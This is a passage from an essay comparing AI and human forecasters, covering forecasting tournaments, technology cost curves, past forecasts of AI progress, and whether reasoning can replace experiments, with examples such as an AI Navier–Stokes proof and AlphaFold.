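In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions a season. Two humans took the first two places in the Spring 2026 Cup, and Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen's AI came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the Summer Cup. On August 20, eight days before the next Cup opened, a bot called laertes led with 661 points to the best human's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and cautions that the Cup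 is closer to an exhibition match than a strict test. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best humans in the Cup. With so few questions, luck largely decides who finishes first, but it is hard to explain by luck alone why several bots were near the top in two successive seasons.

### Why parity doesn't settle the question

We can test Narayanan and Kapoor's view by seeing whether AI levels off near the best human forecasters or keeps improving. Matching those forecasters wouldn't settle the question, because we don't know how much of their error is irreducible. The superforecasters' Brier score of about 0.097 might consist of 0.09 irreducible error and 0.007 reducible error, or of 0.04 irreducible and 0.057 reducible, and an AI system could match that score in either case.

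Even when two forecasters have equal scores, disagreement between them can reveal some reducible error. If one says 70% and the other says 50% from the same information, they can't both have the best possible probability. Their average reducible error is at least the square of half the difference between their forecasts, which here is 0.1² = 0.01. In the spring contest, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by more when they won, so the teams clearly didn't make identical forecasts. Researchers could easily test for reducible error without better AI by checking whether a mixture of both teams' forecasts beats either team's alone.

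AI might also stay near the human level temporarily for reasons unrelated to the limit. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, including human forecasts and the reasoning behind them. Many are also given market prices, which summarize what human bettors think. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and exactly matched the price on 26 of 122 questions.

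Dominus measured how much seeing market prices helps. ForecastBench's own test models, which can't search the web, scored 51.5 on market questions without the price, barely better than always saying 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it. Of 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, showed good signs of beating them, and with so many entries, even those two results could be luck.

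The Financial Times found something similar when it tested an AI system on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market, and by its own explanation it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment notes that superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut in September 2025, while the AI was below 90% for a time. The cut happened, but on one question a forecast of 100% beats a forecast of 90% by only 0.01 Brier points.

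A system that copies the market will stop improving when it matches the market, even if better forecasts are possible. Training on outcomes can avoid this limit, because the model learns from what happened rather than from what people expected. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment in which the company Mantic trained an open model this way and raised its score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8. That only matched one of the best general models of the time.

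People also forecast better with help from AI. The same review cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. If professionals consult the systems they compete against, the gap could stay small even as both improve. Narayanan and Kapoor allow their human teams only simple automated tools, so a fair test of their prediction would have to limit the help humans get.

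Current AI forecasters don't seem to have reached their own limit. De Neufville says they can't open some web pages, sometimes misuse probability, and miss connections a person would make. A year earlier, he had argued that the best language models couldn't compete with top human forecasters. He now thinks thorough research can replace much of what he had attributed to judgment. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and he estimates that it does a week of his work in half an hour.

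### How large a lead would count

Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead must be to count as "meaningful", but a small lead might come from better calibration alone. The correction formula improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016, most of the 0.020 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025.

A reasonable standard for "much better" would be the superforecasters' lead over ordinary people, which most forecasters regard as large and which was 6.1 index points in October. An AI system with the same lead over the superforecasters would have an index of 75 and a Brier score of about 0.063, about a third lower than theirs. Minor human failings would be hard-pressed to explain that gap. On Alexander's scale for estimating the ceiling, AI has been gaining about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, a system starting level with the professionals would need about two years to reach 56, his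 lowest guess at the ceiling.

A single contest would be enough to detect a 10-point lead, but small leads would take much longer. In the spring contest, the average score over 99 questions was accurate to within about 3.6 points. Accuracy improves with the square root of the number of questions, so measuring the gap to within 1 point would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 contests of that size.

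The choice of questions matters as much as their number. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If such a price is right, a better forecaster has almost nothing to gain. AI could stop improving on these questions even if it could still reduce much of its error on less certain ones.

AI may already be better than people at financial forecasting. Preseen's bot beat every human in a Metaculus tournament about financial markets, according to Astral Codex Ten. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) compared quarterly earnings forecasts from the company Samaya with Wall Street's estimates, and the AI won 40 of 50 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least that good would happen about once in 84,000 tries. But analysts tend to guess too low, and about 75%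 of large American companies report higher earnings than analysts predicted in a typical quarter. A program could therefore win many of these comparisons by raising every estimate a little. That would remove some reducible error, but people could have removed it too. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also concerned geopolitical events, such as elections, and nobody has yet shown that AI clearly forecasts those better than a team of professionals.

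### Events further ahead

Almost all of this evidence concerns the near future. The questions in Metaculus's spring contest had answers within about five months. ForecastBench's questions cover dates from a week to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment points out that the answers known so far are mostly for the shortest periods. The ten-year questions from the first human round won't have answers until 2034.

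Long-range questions that resolve early can mislead. The question about landing on Mars by 2030, for example, can only resolve early if somebody lands there. Scoring such questions before their closing dates would therefore count mostly events that happened, and would favor whoever gave the highest probabilities. ForecastBench's dataset questions avoid this problem because they ask about the same statistic on up to eight fixed dates. They will eventually show how quickly AI's advantage or disadvantage changes as forecasts look further ahead, though only for things like prices and inflation.

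Some indirect evidence suggests that AI forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. A language model's own knowledge ends when its training does, so later events are further in its future. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites the Daily Oracle benchmark, which tested models on news events spread over four years. As the training data aged, accuracy fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and by 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models recent articles reduced the loss but didn't remove it. The decline shows how much accuracy the models lose without fresh news, but not whether people would lose more or less over the same distance. The view that intelligence helps less in the long run depends on that comparison.

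### Questions that begin with "if"

Many questions about technology are conditional, such as what will happen to a hospital's staff if it buys scan-reading software. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expect it to improve gradually. The institute is preparing a better test.

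A correct conditional forecast can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose half of all hospitals are growing and half are shrinking. Of the growing ones, 80% buy the software and 90% hire more radiologists. Of the shrinking ones, 20% buy it and 10% hire more radiologists. Within each group, buying the software has no effect on hiring. Even so, 74% of the hospitals that buy it will hire more radiologists, compared with 26% of the others. An AI could give exactly these probabilities, earn good Brier scores, and still mislead a director who took the difference between them as the effect of buying.

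To find the effect, a forecaster has to compare hospitals that are alike in everything except the software. Alexander suggests that AI could do this by making a separate forecast for every combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, far too many for a team of people but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has measured how well it works.

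Such forecasts are difficult to check because the director either buys the software or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building a civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to find the decision's true effect, then compare it with the AI's forecast. The game has simpler rules than any real society, so the AI's scores matter less than whether it does worse on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

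## How well technologies have been foreseen

AI forecasters are too new to have a record on questions that take decades to answer, but human forecasters have one. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. The list included two-way pocket phones, which arrived, and artificial moons to light large areas at night, which didn't. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half of the forecasts had come true on time.

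In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory compare Albright's result with several others and add a result of their own. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology around 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Share correct |
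|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list, in Albright's review | 33 | The innovation had arrived by 2000 | About 80% in computers and communication, under 50% in other fields |
| A collection that Fye and colleagues scored in 2013 | 1 to 10 | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38% to 39% |
| The same collection | 11 or more | The event happened close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Scenarios for mental health care, written in 1981 | 30 | The scenario came true, or failed to, as predicted | 72% |
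| Military technologies, in Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% may come from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the event had to happen after 14 to 26 years, so a technology that arrived after 12 years counted as a miss. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if a company had sold the technology, an army had used it or engineers had fully tested it by 2020, however early that happened. Fye's figures therefore depend heavily on timing, while Kott and Perconti's depend mostly on whether the forecaster had the right technology in mind.

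We can also roughly estimate from Kott and Perconti's figures how many of the military misses were only late. Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1, and the 81 forecasts lost about 19 points in total. But at least 72 described technologies on which engineers had made significant progress and were still working. The other nine forecasts account for at most nine of the lost points, so at least half of the loss came from technologies that hadn't arrived but still might. This is a lenient test of whether a forecast was right about the technology itself, since engineers have been making progress on fusion power for seventy years without building a commercial plant.

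### Why hit rates are hard to interpret

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed studies like these for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019). He concluded that it is hard to learn much from them because old forecasts are often too vague to judge, they rarely come with probabilities, and nobody knows how hard they were to get right.

The military forecasts have all three problems. The judges had to guess what some forecasters had meant. When a forecaster wrote that something was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti treated this as a prediction that it would happen, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. Some of the forecasts were also easy. One was that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions, which Soviet tanks had been able to do since the 1980s.

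The mental health scenarios were better designed, because the forecasters predicted that nine would happen and nine wouldn't. They were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. But most specific scenarios never happen, so someone who answered "no" every time might also have done better than a coin.

None of these hit rates accounts for inventions that the forecasters left out. A forecaster could get a perfect score with ten safe predictions while missing everything important. Kott and Perconti say that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as predicting one that never comes, but they didn't try to count the technologies that forecasters missed.

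Both Albright's review and the military study found that forecasts were more accurate for information technologies than for physical ones. In the military study, Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for those with mainly physical effects, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The least accurate group, at 50%, was forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets. This group scored low partly because its nine forecasts include two contradictory pairs, so at most seven could have been correct. For example, one source expected aircraft to carry powerful lasers, and another expected no laser weapons on aircraft.

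Albright thought the computing forecasts succeeded because computers and communication equipment had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and people could already see this in 1967. If he is right, the forecasters did well by following a trend, and statisticians can test how far such trends can be trusted.

### Cost as a random walk

Two rules describe how the cost of a technology tends to fall. Moore's law began as a prediction about the number of transistors on a chip, but its general form is that cost falls by about the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which dates from 1936, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means using only the data available at some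 past date to forecast what happened later, and found that Wright's law did best.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. This makes sense if production grows at a steady rate g. Total production to date is then proportional to e^(gt). If cost is proportional to total production to the power −w, as Wright's law says, it is also proportional to e^(−wgt), which is the exponential fall over time that Moore's law predicts.

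Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of Moore's law should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + μ + shock

Here μ is the trend, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and the shock is a random number whose typical size is K. Each shock carries over in full to later years, so if a factory fire makes a product 10% more expensive than expected, the model starts the next year from the higher price.

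A forecaster doesn't know μ, so she estimates it by averaging the last m yearly changes. Her expected squared error for τ years ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the τ future shocks, each of which adds K² to the squared error. The second comes from the error in her estimate of the trend. She averages m past changes, so the estimate has a squared error of K²/m. Her forecast repeats that error in each of the τ years, which adds τ²K²/m to the squared error.

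Suppose a forecaster has 15 years of data and forecasts 10 years ahead. The sum in brackets is 10 + 100/15, or about 16.7. If she knew the trend perfectly, it would be 10. The typical error is K times the square root of this sum, so knowing the trend perfectly would reduce the error from about 4.1K to 3.2K, a reduction of only 23%.

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimate a trend of about −10% a year and a K of 0.15. The table uses these values to show typical errors at different distances into the future, for forecasts based on 15 years of data.

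| Years ahead | Typical error with an estimated trend | Typical error with a perfectly known trend | Reduction (in log cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.4 | 13% |
| 10 | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 1.6 | 23% |
| 20 | Factor of 2.8 | Factor of 2.0 | 35% |
| 30 | Factor of 4.1 | Factor of 2.3 | 42% |

Knowing the trend helps more the further ahead one forecasts, which is the opposite of what Barak and Edelman's sketched curve would suggest. It also helps more when there is little data. With two years of data, perfect knowledge of the trend would cut the typical ten-year error by 59%. The technologies people most want to foresee have short records or none, so a mind that could work out the trend from how a device is made would have its largest advantage with those technologies.

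The errors also vary widely between technologies. Milk in the United States has a K of about 0.02, so a ten-year cost forecast by someone who knew the trend would typically be off by about 6%. DNA sequencing has a K of 0.83, so the same kind of forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 14. In general, the faster a technology improves, the less predictable its cost is.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, using more than 6,000 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size because one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. The model fitted well once they adjusted it for this. With the adjustment, perfect knowledge of the trend cuts the typical error in the ten-year example by 22%, almost the same as before.

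Farmer and Lafond's test of trends was easier than real forecasting. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power and crude oil. They chose these using the whole record, which nobody would have had when the forecasts began. Their results therefore show how reliable trends are for technologies that turned out to improve.

### Are the shocks really chance?

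The shocks in the model limit how well anyone can forecast from past costs alone, but a forecaster who knows more could anticipate some of them. In the 2000s, for example, solar panels stopped getting cheaper for several years, partly because Germany's generous subsidies raised demand faster than the supply of purified silicon could grow. This appears in Farmer and Lafond's data only as a run of bad shocks, but somebody who had read the German law and knew how long it takes to build a silicon plant could have expected a shortage.

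*From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of reaching orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but that progress became faster around 2010. A forecaster couldn't have predicted the speedup from the earlier costs alone. An engineer who understood that a company could land and reuse its rockets might have given faster progress a good chance, but she would also have had to judge whether the company would survive its early failures. The paper projects that the cost will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram to $300 by 2040 if the amount of cargo keeps growing at 13.3% a year.

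Other shocks depend on wars, elections and decisions that nobody has made yet. In the ten-year example, 77% of the typical error remains, and we don't know how much of that comes from these shocks and how much from shocks that a better-informed forecaster could foresee. A superintelligence might therefore reduce the error by more than 23%, but the cost curves show that it would have to understand the causes of particular shocks to do much better than that.

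### Experts against trend lines

In energy, formulas have predicted costs better than human experts have, even though the experts know about subsidies and factories and the formulas ignore both. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested expert panels against Moore's and Wright's laws on six technologies, using forecasts made in various past years for costs in 2019. The formulas' central estimates were closer to the real costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. Yet for 2030 the experts generally give narrower ranges than the formulas do.

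Some of the experts' error was clearly reducible, since anyone could have made better forecasts with a one-line rule. Experts' knowledge may still be useful, because a panel that started from the trend and adjusted it might beat both the formulas and the experts' original forecasts. All the methods, including the formulas, underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because government policies and markets changed the whole energy sector at once. Someone with a better understanding of energy policy might have reduced the formulas' error.

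Battery price forecasts are an extreme case. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025), a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts put the price of battery packs for electric trucks at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024, 26 years earlier than forecast, although the experts were right that batteries would get much cheaper.

The same paper finds that the price falls by 28% with each doubling of total production, and projects a price of $27 in 2050. The price would fall from $100 to $27 after only four doublings. At the recent growth rate of 60% a year, production would double four times in about six years. The date when the price reaches $27 therefore depends almost entirely on when growth slows, which can't be inferred from the learning curve.

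Experts sometimes overestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Some of the forecasters may have wanted the plants to be built, and such bias is another source of error that can be reduced.

Asking experts about things they can see is more promising. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a device is and how much each buyer needs it customized. Researchers then look up how quickly similar technologies have become cheaper. When they tried this on solar panels, wind turbines and solar thermal plants, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with the real costs. Three technologies are a small sample, and wide ranges overlap easily. But the method estimates a trend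 for a device that hardly anyone has built yet, and the random walk formula suggests that knowing the trend matters most for such devices.

For such young technologies, the choice of model can matter as much as the data. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows this for electrolyzers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Forecasters have to decide whether a factory in one country learns from production in another, and whether different designs learn from each other. Different reasonable choices lead to very different cost forecasts, even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of production. A better mind could settle some of this disagreement by working out or looking up facts, such as how much the designs have in common.

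### Forecasts of AI progress

AI is the most recent large test of technology forecasting, and forecasters have mostly underestimated its progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

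The tournament's participants also predicted how well AI would do on three standard tests by mid-2025. Superforecasters gave probabilities of 7% to 20% to the results that AI achieved, and experts gave 21% to 44%. But both groups overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists many later forecasting errors, including his own. He had joined a panel that compares forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public. The table gives some of the numbers.

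| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
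| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

On the first two tests, Todd's forecasts were already higher than most. Superforecasters and the public did worst overall, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

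The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven problems, called the Millennium Prize problems. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of this kind. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

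Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, a few months before AI solved a Millennium problem, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that this would happen that year. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But the AI systems predicted the event no better than the humans did, even though they had done about as well as the best humans in general forecasting contests.

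People inside the AI companies might have given much better odds, since they could test models that nobody else had seen. If so, part of the outsiders' error came from missing information. A superintelligence without access to the companies would have had to use what the public models could do to infer how strong the hidden ones were.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd gives several reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster than usual for about a year, and he didn't know whether this would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Choosing the midpoint was reasonable given the evidence he had, so some of the error may have been unavoidable at the time.

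Todd also misread test scores. On an exponential curve, a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks small. Someone who expects two more points each period will predict a score of 10% after three more periods, but if the score keeps doubling, it will be 32%. Todd says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes, which he did by the end of 2025.

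He was cautious about mathematics partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems that already have known answers and having new ideas. He was wrong about how these systems work. A forecaster who understood them well enough might have known that the gap was small, so this is the best candidate on his list for a mistake that greater intelligence alone could have prevented.

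Giving extra weight to the status quo may have made forecasts of AI progress worse. The habit works well in other areas because most things change slowly and most dramatic predictions turn out wrong. Alexander calls AI "a forecasting anomaly", where the usual techniques seem to fail. But the habit served forecasters well on the economy. Most of them expected AI to have no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd notes that they were right.

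Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. Their view is easier to understand because these forecasts aren't independent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a world in which AI improves much faster than expected, and results on ten different tests would all exceed her central forecasts in that world. If it comes about, she will miss ten times but will have made at most one mistake. Todd's long list could be evidence of little more than one unlikely event.

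But this can't easily explain why the misses have continued for several years. Forecasters made the predictions above in 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and each time they could learn from earlier surprises. If well-calibrated central forecasts are too low half the time, four independent rounds would all be too low about one time in sixteen. This is some evidence, though not overwhelming, that forecasters adjusted too slowly.

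### Forecasts that were too fast

Some people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later raised that estimate to about 75%, a pace at which a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. The scenario was still among the more accurate forecasts, and it underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

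Ramez Naam thinks forecasts like these are much less accurate than the test scores suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with figures OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. Researchers often measure AI's ability by how long a task would take a person. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, estimates based on test results were 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

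Naam and Todd are partly talking about different things. A forecaster could be wrong that AI would do badly on FrontierMath and still be right that it would struggle with long, messy projects at a company. But revenue, which isn't a laboratory test, also beat the forecasts. The comparison shows that judgments of a forecaster depend heavily on which question someone chose to ask.

The same person can do well on some kinds of forecast and badly on others. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* held up. Kokotajlo foresaw that programs trained to predict text would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves to reason better, and later act as agents. Nardo attributes this success largely to taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when they led to conclusions that sounded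 like science fiction. There are no such lines for politics, and Kokotajlo's predictions about politics and culture mostly failed.

That fits the older record, in which people foresaw computers better than other technologies and simple formulas were more accurate than energy experts. Much of the human error in forecasting steady trends therefore seems reducible without superhuman intelligence, if forecasters are willing to believe the trend and have some way of knowing when it will end. People who extrapolated the speed of airliners in the 1960s were badly wrong, because passenger planes today fly no faster than they did then. Telling in advance which trends will continue is harder, and the record contains few tests of how well anyone can do it.

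### AI forecasters on technology

AI systems now make forecasts about technology too. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic let customers ask conditional questions, such as what would follow if a certain treatment worked. Hardly any long-range forecasts of this kind have resolved. The Millennium problem question did resolve quickly, and the AI forecasters' estimate of 5% was a clear miss.

Researchers can get faster answers by testing models on discoveries made after the models' training data ends. Wu describes a test of six leading models on 4,760 scientific breakthroughs, which found that they could recognize science but not forecast it. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, has released a broader set of tests called PreScience. It covers how a research team forms, what earlier work the team builds on, what it contributes, and how other scientists respond. Even complete failure on such tests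 wouldn't show that the breakthroughs were unpredictable, because a better model might have predicted them.

Alexander's question about halving the rate of colds by 2040 is typical of the forecasting questions still unresolved. The two AI systems put the chance at 7% and 8.8%, and the human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%. FutureSearch's 7% depended on four steps: finding a treatment, getting it through trials in time, persuading people to use it, and measuring the result. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four would be about 6%.

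A forecaster could be badly wrong about the biology and still give a good answer if she was right that few people would bother with a nasal spray. The outcome in 2040 will also provide little evidence of who forecasts better. If the rate of colds hasn't halved, a forecast of 7% will get a Brier score of 0.005 and a forecast of 8.8% will get 0.008. To find out whether AI foresees technology better than people do, someone would have to ask both about hundreds of inventions and wait to see what happened.

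## Whether reasoning can replace experiments

A superintelligence wouldn't have to wait decades to learn which inventions work if it could derive the answers from what people already know. Yudkowsky made the boldest claim of this kind in *That Alien Message* (2008), which combines a short story with an argument. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though he didn't claim that the superintelligence would be sure of it or even prefer it to Newton's.

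### The falling apple

In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a code, at one bit per second. People on this version of Earth have an average IQ of 140. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture from another universe. They have ten years to think about each picture before the next one arrives. Within a few pictures, they have worked out most of the physics of the senders' world.

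Yudkowsky accepts that data limits what anyone can infer, but thinks the limit is much higher than people imagine. One bit of data can rule out, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities. A million bits could therefore single out one theory from 2^1,000,000, and the laws of physics take far fewer than a million bits to write down.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that most of those bits are useless for the purpose. A video of two falling apples doesn't show that masses attract each other. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and hang half a meter apart, gravity moves each about a billionth of a meter towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A faint breeze moves them much more. To measure this attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus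 with heavy lead balls and shield it from drafts.

Many other theories fit the video. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's theory, the superintelligence would have to assume a huge unseen mass below the picture. titotal adds that the apple and grass pictures in the post were generated by software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

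Bayes' rule shows why more video of the same kind wouldn't help much:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the video under theory A / chance of the video under theory B)

For an apple that falls one meter, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by less than a billionth of a meter, while one pixel might cover a millimeter. The fraction is therefore almost exactly 1, and the odds barely change. Solomonoff's weights favor short programs, so if general relativity takes 100 bits more to write down than Newton's theory, the odds against it start at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰ to 1.

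titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would think these theories likely, which is more than he wrote. As a claim about merely thinking of general relativity, his sentence is plausible. One of titotal's own examples even helps it, since Einstein started from the thought that nobody in a closed room could tell gravity from the acceleration of a spaceship. But a list of ideas that includes the right one isn't foresight unless the forecaster can tell which one it is. Yudkowsky's story agrees with titotal here. After the first picture, two theories survive years of study by the best minds on the planet, and the first 128 bits of the second picture eliminate one of them.

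ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes Albert, a system that explores five simulated worlds whose hidden laws are unlike Earth's. ARIA, a British research funding agency, found that the leading models had improved sharply in about six months, but did much better in some worlds than in others. Albert learns by trial and error, so the test measures how well it uses experiments, not whether it can do without them. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a test closer to Yudkowsky's claim. They would give an AI everything people knew before a historic breakthrough, carefully remove all later knowledge, and see whether it makes the breakthrough too.

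### Mathematics

Reasoning can solve mathematical problems without experiments on the physical world. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an AI system's proof that it can. In the solution, a smooth outside force drives a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite.

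About 10,000 agents (copies of a model that work on their own and exchange messages) found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. If all of them had run for the whole time, they would have done about 100 years of continuous work. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours. This check rejects a wrong proof even if it would convince a reader.

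The agents had human help. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI's staff first gave them an easier problem about fluids without friction, which about 100 agents solved in some 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to build an infinite speed out of endless layers of well-behaved flows, though the force in their version wasn't smooth.

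The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had used OpenAI's tools on related problems, suggests that the company may have benefited from his unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw it. The dispute affects who deserves credit, but either way the ideas were developed without a laboratory.

A mathematician who has a proof doesn't need to forecast the answer, but the proof establishes only what follows from the equations. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so the result has no immediate practical use, according to Quanta Magazine. Learning what water does where the equations fail would still require measurements or a model of the molecules.

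### Protein structure

For decades, it seemed that scientists might need a separate experiment to find the shape of each protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape can take months or years. In the 1960s Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein can refold by itself in a test tube, which means that the order of its amino acids is enough to fix its shape. In principle, then, anyone with the sequence and enough computing power could calculate the shape from physics.

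Google DeepMind's AlphaFold uses a different method. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network uses these clues to predict the position of every atom and to estimate how far off each part of the prediction is likely to be.

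In 2020 AlphaFold achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in CASP, a contest where teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The organizers regard scores of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. They rated about 35% of the predictions as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many uses.

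AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public archive since 1971. Predicted shapes now outnumber those measurements by more than a thousand to one, so reasoning has replaced many experiments, but only after half a century of experimental work. Nobody has obtained similar results from physics alone. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that a better method can get much more out of existing data, but it gives little reason to think that a superintelligence could have predicted the shapes without that data.

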